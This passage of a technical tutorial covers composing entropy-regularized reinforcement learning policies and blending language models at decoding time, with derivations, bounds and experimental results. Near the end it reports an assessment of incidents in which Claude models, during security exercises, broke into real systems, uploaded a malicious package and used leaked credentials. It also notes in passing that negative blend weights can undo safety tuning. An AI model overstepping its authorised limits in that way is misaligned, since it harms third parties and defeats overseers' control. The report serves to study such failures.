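Haarnoja and colleagues turned this reasoning into bounds. For an equal blend at a temperature of 1, the optimal action value Q* satisfies

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_\Sigma(s,a)-C^*(s,a)$$

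where C* solves

$$C(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\tfrac12 D_{1/2}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)+\max_{a'}C(s',a')\right]$$

D₁⸝₂ is the Rényi divergence of order ½, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Half of this divergence came to 0.51 in the hall. The paper's main text omits the factor ½, which leaves the bound true but looser, while the proof in the appendix includes it. C* is the total disagreement that an adversary could accumulate by steering the agent to wherever the two policies differ most.

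A second bound limits the loss from acting on the average. The value of the blended policy is at least Q* − D*, where

$$D(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\Sigma}\left[C^*(s',a')+D(s',a')\right]$$

Haarnoja and colleagues expect this bound to be quite loose, and it is in a simple case. Suppose the two policies disagree by 0.51 in every state and γ is 0.9. Then C* is 4.6 and D* is 41, far more than most deliveries could be worth. But the blended policy is still optimal, because the average overestimates every action by the same 4.6, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. The harm comes from overestimating some actions more than others, as happened at the junction.

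### GPI for entropy-regularized policies

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, extended GPI to policies of this kind. Their agent follows

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\left(\frac1\alpha\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)\right)$$

where Q^πᵢ is the value of base policy i under the new objective, including its entropy bonuses. They proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every base policy, in every state. The proof resembles the one for ordinary GPI. If the agent chooses once by this rule instead of following base policy i, its expected value rises by α times a divergence between the two policies, and a divergence is never negative.

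Hunt and colleagues obtain these values from successor features by adding the expected entropy bonuses to every entry of ψ. The task weights add up to 1, so the bonuses count exactly once in the total. Unlike additive composition, this method requires the agent to observe all the features during training.

GPI errs in the opposite direction from additive composition. At the junction, it gives the left turn a value of 1.28, which is too low because GPI evaluates only the two existing policies in the hall. Each of these strongly favours one door, so it collects less entropy bonus than a policy that chooses evenly.

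### Learning the correction

Hunt and colleagues also found a way to remove the overestimate completely. Divergence correction subtracts a learned term C from the average, where C solves

$$C(s,a)=-\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'\mid s')^b\,\pi_2(a'\mid s')^{1-b}\,e^{-C(s',a')/\alpha}\right]$$

The corrected action value, bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C, is optimal for the blended objective. We can show this by starting with the weighted average, without a correction, and repeatedly applying the soft Bellman update, which replaces each action value with the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. By the rearrangement above, the first update gives the average minus the disagreement one step ahead. The second also subtracts the disagreement two steps ahead, with most weight on the actions the agent is likely to take. After every update, the estimate is the average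 minus some C. These updates converge to the optimal values from any bounded starting point, so C converges to the exact amount by which the average overestimates those values.

Haarnoja's bound uses nearly the same recursion but takes the largest C among the next actions. Divergence correction keeps C inside the sum, so the agent can steer away from future disagreements instead of being penalized for the worst of them. The three methods give these values at the junction.

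| Turn | GPI | Divergence correction | Additive composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the hall | 1.28 | 1.61 | 2.07 |
| Right, to the desk | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

At a temperature of 1, the robot's choices remain quite random. It turns left 57 per cent of the time under additive composition, 45 per cent with the correction and 37 per cent under GPI. A lower temperature would make the correct choice more frequent, but the base policies would also differ more sharply.

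Before the switch, the designer also has to train a network for C that takes b as an input, so that the overseer can choose any mix later. Training can reuse the experience collected for the base policies and doesn't require the agent to observe every feature. However, Hunt and colleagues trained a separate correction for each pair of policies, and twenty policies form 190 pairs. The theorem also covers blends of three or more policies, but C then depends on a whole list of weights and becomes much harder to learn. Hunt and colleagues suggest that GPI may be more practical in such cases.

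They also tried a version that needs less computation. It learns C only for the equal blend and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other blends. At b = 0.1, for example, the correction is 36 per cent of the learned one. This shortcut assumes that the policies are bell-shaped and equally wide, which is rarely true in practice.

A designer who has to train a network that takes b as an input anyway could have it learn the blended action values directly. Such a network is also optimal in principle, and Hunt and colleagues used one as a comparison. But it needs the features during training and has to learn the whole value of every blend, while a correction network has little to learn where the base policies agree.

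### Stacking blocks and pushing a cylinder

Haarnoja and colleagues tested additive composition on a physical Sawyer robot arm. Training one policy to stack Lego blocks took less than two hours. They trained another to avoid a fixed obstacle while approaching the target block. They then placed the obstacle in the way and ran each policy ten times.

| Policy | Successful stacks | Behaviour near the obstacle |
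|---|---|---|
| Avoidance only | 0% | Brought the block close to its target |
| Stacking only | 30% | Collided every time |
| Composed | 100% | Avoided it every time |

The composed policy succeeded in all ten trials at a task that neither base policy could do reliably. Its true success rate could still be only about 75 per cent, and the test used just one obstacle position. The objectives were also compatible, since the avoidance policy had been rewarded for approaching the same block.

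Haarnoja and colleagues made a wider comparison with a simulated arm that pushed a cylinder across a table. They trained policies to push the cylinder to a line on the left, in the middle, on the right or at the bottom. They then compared a composed policy, which had to push it to the point where two lines cross, with a policy trained directly for that point. They used three learning methods: soft Q-learning, which produces entropy-regularized policies; DDPG, which produces deterministic ones; and NAF, which assumes that the action values form a single smooth peak. The results table gives the average final distance from the target, with the target lines one unit apart.

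| Target | Soft Q-learning: direct / composed | DDPG: direct / composed | NAF: direct / composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.24 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.43 |

With soft Q-learning, composed policies did at least as well as directly trained ones. The small improvements mean little because results varied widely between runs. An entropy-regularized policy for one line leaves the cylinder anywhere along it, so the second objective can determine where. DDPG policies composed just as well, even though the bounds give no guarantee for deterministic policies. The theory thus explains why some blends should work but doesn't rule out others. NAF gave both the best and the worst composed result.

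The Boltzmann policy is easy to compute for a robot with three possible actions. When an arm's torques are continuous, its actions can't all be listed, so soft Q-learning uses another network to sample them. Haarnoja and colleagues had to retrain this network for each blend, though this required no new experience and took almost no time compared with training from scratch. Hunt and colleagues avoided the retraining by sampling 1,000 candidate actions at every decision and choosing among them according to their blended values.

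### Where each method fails

Hunt and colleagues designed three pairs of tasks on an 8-by-8 grid to show how the methods differ. In the left-right pair, the rewards lie on opposite sides. The best plan is to commit to one side, so GPI did well, but additive composition failed to commit to a direction.

In the left-up pair, the agent can pursue both rewards at once by heading for the top-left corner. Additive composition did well on this pair, but GPI did not consistently exploit the overlap between the rewards.

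The third pair, which Hunt and colleagues call "tricky", resembles the courier's hall and desk. In one corner, each task pays 1 at a different place. In the opposite corner, both tasks pay 0.75 at the same place. An equal blend earns 0.5 per step in the first corner and 0.75 in the second, so the agent should go to the second. Additive composition values the first corner as if the agent could collect both rewards of 1. GPI fails because either old policy would turn back after one step towards the shared corner, as in the earlier example with two northward turns. GPI chose correctly for the courier because the desk was only one step away. Divergence correction found the best policy for all three pairs.

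The next experiments used tricky tasks for simulated bodies. With a moving point, additive composition did poorly and GPI did significantly worse than divergence correction. With a five-jointed arm, only divergence correction and the directly trained network reached for the shared target. GPI also largely succeeded with a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant", but the directly trained network did not learn a good policy for the ant. The version of the correction that takes less computation did almost as well as the full one except with the moving point, where it needed the GPI value as a minimum.

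Divergence correction was the only method that worked in every case, but the agent did not explore well enough by itself with the arm and the ball, so Hunt and colleagues also trained it to reach the shared target and added that experience to the data. An overseer who chooses a blend after training may have no such data. The temperature also needed tuning for each body, from 0.05 for the arm to 1 for the point. If it was too low, the policies often learned only one solution and all the methods behaved alike, while a temperature that was too high made the policies too random to perform well.

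### Other combinations and later work

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extended divergence correction from weighted averages to any bounded function f of the old rewards, such as their minimum. The agent first applies f to the old action values, then learns a correction K. They proved that K is itself the optimal value function of an auxiliary task with the reward

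$$\kappa(s,a,s')=f\big(\{r_k\}\big)+\gamma V_f(s')-f\big(\{Q_k(s,a)\}\big)$$

Here V_f is the soft value computed from the combined action values, and the reference policy for the auxiliary task is the Boltzmann policy those values produce. Standard algorithms can therefore learn the correction, even from old data. In a small maze where the agent could go to either of two walls, the correction converged much faster than the full value function. The designer still has to choose f before learning K, so an unforeseen combination requires further training.

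Until then, the overseer can use one-sided bounds, which Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) derive for many functions of the old rewards. If the new reward is the largest of the old rewards at every step, its optimal action value is at least the largest of the old optimal action values. If the new reward is the smallest at every step, its optimal action value is at most the smallest of the old ones. Taking the minimum is a stricter "and" than averaging, because doing well on one objective cannot make up for failing another.

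An agent can also learn how to mix its policies. *Composing Task-Agnostic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) keeps a set of simple skills fixed and trains a network to weight them in each state. A simulated ant that could walk in four directions learned to cross a maze this way, while three standard methods failed. But the weighting network has to be trained on the new task, so this method does not retarget the agent at run time.

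*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) adds entropy to the forward-backward model. The direction of the task vector sets the objective, and its length sets how random the policy is, from uniform at length 0 to nearly deterministic as the length approaches 1. This lets the agent pursue objectives that no per-step reward can express. For example, an overseer might want the courier to divide its trips evenly between two equally good roads to spread the wear. Under any reward weights, always taking the same road would be at least as good as alternating.

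Bagatella and colleagues proved that an exactly trained model contains a nearly optimal policy for any differentiable function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The proof doesn't identify the task vector that gives that policy, so the agent has to search for it, but it can do this without retraining its networks.

### Choosing a method

An overseer can first compute two values for each action, one by GPI and one by additive composition. If the learned values are accurate, the optimal value lies between them. When one action's GPI value exceeds every other action's additive value, that action is the best and no correction is needed. At the junction, the left turn's range of 1.28 to 2.07 includes the right turn's 1.80, so these two methods cannot determine which turn is better.

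If the ranges overlap, the choice depends on how the base policies relate. GPI is safer when the objectives conflict and the agent should commit to one of them, when the blend involves many policies, or when the overseer needs a guaranteed minimum. Additive composition is better when the policies give similar probabilities to the same actions in the states the blend will visit, which the overseer can check by computing −log Σ π₁ᵇπ₂¹⁻ᵇ on recorded trips. Divergence correction is worth the extra effort when the designer knows in advance which two objectives an overseer will want to blend, expects the best compromise to differ from both base policies, and has data that covers that compromise.

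## Changing a language model's objective while it generates text

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability. In reinforcement learning terms, the network is a policy, the state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the old text with the chosen token added.

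After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it by training it further for a reward. The reward often comes from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer. Tuning normally includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, such as the model before tuning, to keep the text fluent and prevent the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. This penalty makes the tuned model an entropy-regularized policy, so an overseer with several tuned models can blend them.

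### The exact blend over whole texts

Suppose a complete response y to a prompt x counts as a single action. Tuning then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The constant α sets the price of departing from the reference model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the known solution:

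$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula is the Boltzmann policy again, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, with temperature α. Solving it for r and substituting the result into the objective gives α log Z(x) minus α times a divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero when π equals π*, so the objective is highest there.

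Now suppose developers have tuned several models from the same reference, with the same α, for different rewards rᵢ. Solving the formula for each reward gives

$$r_i(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\log Z_i(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it does not affect the choice among them. Putting the weighted sum of these rewards into the solution gives

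$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_i}=\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\sum_i w_i}\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

If the weights add up to 1, the reference model drops out of the formula, and the best policy is the weighted geometric mean of the tuned models. The overseer can compute it from the tuned models' probabilities without knowing the rewards. The result is exact, unlike additive composition for a robot, because a single action leaves no later states in which the policies could differ.

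### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

A model can't choose among all possible responses at once, so in practice the blend has to apply the formula to each token. Suppose two models write two-token messages about where the courier robot should leave a parcel. Both start with "door" 60 per cent of the time and "front" 40 per cent. After "front", both write "desk". After "door", the first model writes "A" 90 per cent of the time and "B" 10 per cent, and the second does the reverse. The table gives each message's probability in per cent.

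| Message | First model | Second model | Equal blend of whole texts | Equal blend token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door A | 54 | 6 | 23.7 | 30 |
| door B | 6 | 54 | 23.7 | 30 |
| front desk | 40 | 40 | 52.6 | 40 |

The whole-text blend favours the front desk, which is fairly likely under both models. The token-by-token blend starts with "door" 60 per cent of the time because both models give that token the same probability, even though they give very different probabilities for the next one. To match the whole-text blend, it would have to multiply the probability of "door" by √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6 before choosing. The same factor appears in the courier's hall example, and its negative logarithm is the divergence term that additive composition leaves out.

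In general, the exact probability of a token depends on every possible continuation:

$$p(t\mid s)\ \propto\ \prod_i\pi_i(t\mid s)^{w_i}\ \sum_{c}\ \prod_i\pi_i(c\mid s,t)^{w_i}$$

Here s is the text so far, t is the next token, and c is a continuation to the end of the response. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the error with GPT-2 in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They multiplied its probabilities for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find physicists who also write. Compared with the whole-text product, the token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Many completions of either prompt can begin with "a", so the token-by-token product favored it. Over 200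 completions, the whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the model's own probabilities for "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with only 0.090 for the token-by-token scores.

Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial texts in parallel. After each token, the method weights each text by how well it fits the product, and it occasionally drops weak texts and copies strong ones. The results approach the exact whole-text blend as the number of partial texts grows. Chan and colleagues combined pairs of prompts or models using ten partial texts. The combination outperformed the better member of the pair on tasks such as database queries and school mathematics, but not on multiple-choice questions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a program could mark the answers to every task right or wrong, so the gains may not carry over to larger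 models or open-ended writing.

### Changing the strength of tuning

The simplest blend combines a tuned model with its own reference. If the tuned model has weight λ and the reference has weight 1 − λ, the whole-text formula gives the model that tuning with a penalty of α/λ would have produced. Liu and colleagues call this decoding-time realignment. At each step, the method averages the two models' logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities:

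$$\text{logits}=\lambda\,h_{\text{tuned}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a polite or a blunt reply, and the tuned model is polite 73 per cent of the time. Setting λ to 2 raises the share of polite replies to 88 per cent, as if the reward for politeness had doubled. The overseer can use λ to change how strongly the reward affects the replies, but cannot use it to reward a different quality.

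Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing realigned models with models retrained at several penalty strengths. In a summarization task, they varied λ from 0.5 to 10, and a larger language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. They found that the original penalty had been too strong, and that the realigned and retrained models generally performed alike, even for λ above 1. This similarity is good evidence that the token-by-token error is small when a model is blended with its own reference. It is weaker evidence about blends of models with conflicting rewards, because those models are more likely to disagree sharply.

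The overseer can also set λ too high. In another test, a model had to turn arguments for and against a policy into prose without adding anything. At λ = 0.011, it invented content. At λ = 2, it did this correctly, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

Running two models doubles the time and memory required. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training one model to imitate the blend, but this requires retraining, which has to be repeated for objectives the new model does not cover.

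### Blending several objectives

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine models tuned for different rewards. At each step, their method raises each model's probability for a token to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product.

Shi and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, blending the resulting models during generation earned 12.8 per cent more reward overall than averaging their parameters into a single model. Blending did worse than retraining a model for the chosen weights when the objectives were harmlessness and humour, but it generally did better than retraining in a summarization task with two objectives. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one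 token at a time may reduce performance.

They also blended three assistants already trained for coding (7 billion parameters), safety (13 billion) and general quality (13 billion). The weights in the table are in that order.

| Model or blend | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxic output (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
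| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Blend (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Blend (0.57, 0.1, 0.33) | 55.0 | 49 | 0.63 | 35.4 |
| Blend (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

The weights gave the overseer control, since the coding score doubled between the first blend and the last. The last blend also beat the coding model on all four measures. But the equal blend was worse at coding than any of the three models, so a blend is not guaranteed to match its components on every measure. The derivation also does not strictly cover this case, because the coding model was trained to imitate examples rather than to maximize a reward.

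The weights can be negative, because the whole-text derivation holds for any numbers. An overseer can therefore reverse an objective without training a model for the opposite one. Someone can also use negative weights to undo a model's safety tuning.

### Guiding each token by its value

Another approach is to score each token by what it is likely to lead to. If Q*(s, t) is the highest value attainable after adding token t, including future penalties for departing from the reference model, the best policy is

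$$\pi^*(t\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(t\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,t)/\alpha}$$

This rule avoids the error in the two-token example because the value of "door" depends on what can follow it. But Q* is usually unknown, and *Transfer Q Star* (2024) identifies estimating it as the bottleneck for this kind of decoding.

Many methods instead train a separate network to predict rewards token by token, and leave the language model unchanged. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses one such network for each objective and lets the user set the objectives' weights. *UniARM* (2026) needs only one network, which takes these weights as input, much as a universal successor feature network does. *PAD* separates the dynamics of text generation from the user's preferences, and in experiments it also worked for preferences not used in training.

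These networks make it easier to add objectives, but the quality of their guidance depends on how accurate their predictions are. *Reinforcement Learning in Inference Time* states that existing methods improve the policy for only one round. GPI also improves the policy for only one round.

### Successor features and GPI in language models

Successor features have rarely been used directly in language models. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, describe their work as the first to use them in text generation. Their method, SF-Gen, steers a model away from unwanted subjects. Only finished texts receive a reward, which is −1 if the text is unwanted and 0 otherwise. Because there is no discounting, the successor features ψ of a partial text are the expected features of the finished text.

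Each subject has its own weights w, and ψᵀw estimates the value Q of a token. The method caps the token's probability at 1 + Q. For example, if a token leads to an unwanted text 70 per cent of the time, its value is −0.7 and the cap is 30 per cent. The overseer adds a subject by fitting new weights to labelled texts with linear regression, and can switch subjects on and off without any training.

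In tests on sentiment and toxicity, SF-Gen outperformed five other methods and matched the best competing method. Cao and colleagues also tried instructing a 6-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic language, which worked significantly less well. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so SF-Gen's advantage over instructions may be smaller now. SF-Gen also evaluates only one policy, so there are no other policies for GPI to compare it with.

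GPI does not need successor features, as Hunt and colleagues point out, and a method for language models has used nearly the same rule without them. In *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), several tuned models each propose ten candidates for the next token. For each candidate, the method estimates the reward of the finished text if the model that proposed it writes the rest, and subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference model. It then picks the candidate with the highest score:

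$$t^*=\arg\max_t\ \max_j\left[Q^{\pi_j}(s,t)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the log ratio that tuning penalises. Apart from the KL penalty, the rule is GPI with tokens as actions and language models as base policies.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method in seven set-ups, mostly by switching between two models. The average reward was up to 1.56 times that of the best earlier decoding method. They also had GPT-4 compare answers to 300 prompts. The combined answers won or tied in 55 to 72 per cent of comparisons against either model alone, and in 50 to 74 per cent against the best of several complete answers sampled from the models. Since these figures include ties, the lower ones are weak evidence of an advantage. Switching helped only if the models were different enough,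 which matches the finding for robots that a useful set of base policies has to be varied.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) is less closely related to successor features. Its "language successor model" predicts in words what will follow an agent's action. Training combines the next state with the predicted description of what comes later, as the Bellman equation for successor features does with numbers. The description can include things nobody listed as features, but a language model has to judge it because the agent can't multiply it by weights.

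### What the methods cost to run

| Method | Work for each token | What the overseer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding-time realignment | 2 language models | The strength of one tuning |
| Product of tuned models | 1 language model per objective | The weights of those objectives |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, with 2 models and 10 partial texts | 20 next-token predictions | The weights of the models |
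| Reward network that takes weights as an input | 1 language model and 1 reward network | The weights of the trained objectives |
| Successor features | 1 language model and a smaller network | Which subjects to avoid |
| GPI over tokens, with 2 models | 2 language models and 20 value estimates | The reward for the finished text |
| New instruction | 1 language model | Anything words can describe |

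Much of this work can run in parallel, but memory use is harder to reduce. Three models with 7 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, take up 42 gigabytes, compared with 14 for one model. Shi and colleagues reduce memory use by storing the models as small sets of changes to a shared network. Models combined in a product must also divide text into the same tokens, unless the method works with individual bytes, as Chan and colleagues' method does for models with different vocabularies. All the blending methods need access to the models' next-token probabilities.

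### Giving the model a new instruction

Most people redirect a language model by writing a new instruction. This also counts as retargeting, because the instruction becomes part of the text the model continues and the network stays the same. An instruction can express objectives that no one listed before training. No choice of the courier's three weights can express "deliver before noon" or "enter the yard only if you are delivering a parcel there", but a language model controlling the courier could be given either in a single sentence.

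No theorem limits how badly a model may follow an instruction, whereas GPI with accurate values guarantees at least the performance of the best base policy. For the product of tuned models, Shi and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks as the models approach their own optima, although the proof covers whole texts rather than the token-by-token version. They also argue that instructions do not give precise control over how much each objective counts. For example, an overseer can write "be a little funnier" but cannot set exactly how much humour that adds.

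*REAR* (2026) lets an overseer adjust the strength of an instruction. It treats a model with a preference written in its prompt as maximising two rewards, one for answering the question and one for satisfying the preference. By the same algebra as before, the second reward is proportional, up to a constant, to the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability with the preference in the prompt and its probability without it. The method chooses among sampled responses using a score based on these two rewards, and the overseer can change the weight on the preference. But the score depends on the model's interpretation of the preference, so it cannot correct a misunderstanding.

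The lack of a bound matters most when a model acts as an agent. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were asked to retrieve a secret from a target machine and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

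Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The models therefore failed by pursuing their objective without enough regard for harm the instructions had not mentioned.

More information in the prompt or transcript helped in some cases but not others. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. For Mythos 5, stronger evidence that its surroundings were real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. A third model stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real, but carried on in most reruns from points in the same transcript.

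Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so their rate in real systems could differ.

Numerical weights would not automatically have prevented these incidents. Leaving out a feature for entering other people's systems would have had the same effect as giving yard entries a weight of zero. With that feature, though, the overseer could have checked the predicted number of entries before approving the objective. An instruction comes with no such prediction, so an overseer who relies on instructions has to state the limits explicitly and run the agent many times in a safe copy of its environment to see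 how often it stays within those limits.

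## Calculating how much performance can be lost

Before approving new weights, an overseer can look at the agent's predicted feature totals. A trained network makes these predictions, so they contain errors. The new objective may also differ a lot from every training objective, or lie partly outside the span of the features. Researchers have derived an upper limit on the performance lost to each of these problems. Like the bounds on additive composition, these limits cover the worst case, so they are often far above the actual loss.

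### Errors in the stored values

With exact values, GPI does at least as well as every base policy. Barreto and colleagues also proved how much of this guarantee survives when the values are estimates. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true action value, for every state, action and base policy. An agent that applies GPI to the estimates then satisfies

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

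The agent may overestimate the value of the action it picks by up to ε and underestimate the value of the best action by up to ε, so a single choice can reduce the return by up to 2ε. The same can happen at the next state, with the loss discounted by γ. If D is the largest total loss from any state, then D ≤ 2ε + γD, which gives D ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

Policy improvement with a single policy has the same penalty, so comparing many policies does not increase it. However, ε is the largest error across all base policies, so adding a policy with poor predictions can weaken the guarantee.

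A small example shows that the limit cannot be lowered in general. An agent has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and −1 per step, and γ is 0.99. Its only base policy always takes the first action, which is worth 100. Taking the second action once and then the first one forever is worth −1 + 0.99 × 100 = 98. If the network estimates both values at 99, each estimate is off by 1 and the two actions tie. If the agent then takes the second action at every step, its return is −100 instead of 100. The loss of 200 equals the limit, 2 × 1/(1 − 0.99).

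For an agent with successor features, the value error is the sum of the errors in the feature totals, each multiplied by its weight. If the courier's predictions are off by up to 0.02 parcels, 0.1 units of energy and 0.06 yard entries, and the weights are (10, −1, −5), the value error is at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. With γ at 0.9, the courier can then lose at most 12 points, slightly more than a parcel is worth. If the overseer raises the yard penalty to 50 to be safe, the value error can reach 3.3 and the maximum loss rises to 66 points. An error of 0.06 yard entries then counts as much as 0.3 parcels, so it can easily change the courier's route.

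Single decisions are easier to check. If the best action's estimate exceeds the next best action's by more than 2ε, the errors cannot have changed the choice. At the junction, the fully loaded courier valued the right turn at 6.2 and the left turn at 2.8, a gap of 3.4, so errors below 1.7 would not change the turn.

### Distance from the nearest training objective

Doing as well as the base policies is little comfort if they are all poor at the new task. Barreto and colleagues therefore also compared the agent with an optimal one. If base policy j is optimal for weights wⱼ, and the overseer supplies w, then

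$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\|w-w_j\|+\epsilon\right)$$

Here φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights.

To prove the bound, let δ be the largest difference in reward at any step between the new task and training task j. The return of any policy differs between the two tasks by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), and so does the best attainable return. Policy j is optimal for task j, so its return on the new task is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best attainable. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives δ ≤ φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖. GPI does at least as well as policy j, apart from a penalty for value errors, and adding this penalty completes the bound.

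Suppose the courier has a base policy for (10, −1, −5) and the overseer raises the yard penalty from 5 to 6. The distance between the old and new weights is 1, and the longest feature vector has two entries of 1, so its length is about 1.41. With exact values and γ at 0.9, the limit on the loss is about 28 points. The actual loss is zero, because the road is the best route under both penalties.

The bound is loose partly because the proof leaves out the agent's gain from improving on policy j. Suppose two actions both earned zero reward in training, so always taking the second was an optimal policy. Under the new objective, the first action earns 0.1 and the second earns −0.1. With γ at 0.99, the old policy loses 20, the maximum under the bound. GPI switches to the first action immediately and loses nothing.

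Distance is also an imperfect measure of how much two objectives differ. Doubling all the weights leaves the best policy unchanged, yet (20, −2, −10) is 11.2 away from (10, −1, −5). The overseer can correct for this by measuring the distance to the nearest positive multiple of wⱼ, because policy j is optimal for every such multiple. The distance also depends on the units the designer uses for each feature.

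Barreto and colleagues suggest using the theorem to decide which policies to store. An agent could add a policy only if its weights are far enough from those it already has, or replace the nearest one when memory is full. In principle, a designer could store enough policies to cover a whole range of weights. Suppose there are three weights, each between −1 and 1, feature vectors are no longer than 1, and γ is 0.99. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 20 then requires a training task within 0.1 of every possible objective, and a regular grid that achieves this has 5,832 policies. The courier needed only three policies to behave optimally from the junction under every allowed weighting.

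### A tighter limit from known returns

If the new objective is a mixture of training objectives, the overseer can obtain a much lower limit. Let V*(w) be the best attainable return from a given starting state. For any coefficients αⱼ that are zero or positive,

$$V^*\Big(\sum_j\alpha_j w_j\Big)\ \le\ \sum_j\alpha_j V^*(w_j)$$

This holds because a single policy is used for the whole mixture, and its return under each wⱼ can't exceed that of the policy trained for wⱼ. Optimistic linear support uses the same fact to choose the next weight vector to train on.

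Suppose the courier has optimal policies for yard penalties of 0 and 5, which earn 7.1 and 5.39 from the junction. A penalty of 2.5 is an equal mixture of the two, so no policy can earn more than (7.1 + 5.39)/2 = 6.25. The road route earns 5.39, so the courier loses at most 0.86. The distance bound on the loss for the same change is 71.

A tester can do this calculation by measuring only the returns from the states where trips begin. If a training policy's return is below the optimum for its objective, the limit rises by the shortfall times αⱼ, without a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The calculation does not cover objectives outside the mixture, such as a penalty of 10 for a courier trained only on penalties of 0 and 5.

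### Objectives the features cannot express

An overseer may want a reward r that no choice of weights can produce. The agent then pursues the fitted reward φᵀw instead. In 2018, Barreto and colleagues extended the bound to this case. If rⱼ is the reward for which base policy j is optimal, then

$$\|Q^*-Q^\pi\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\|r-\phi^\top w\|_\infty+\min_j\|\phi^\top w-r_j\|_\infty+\epsilon\right)$$

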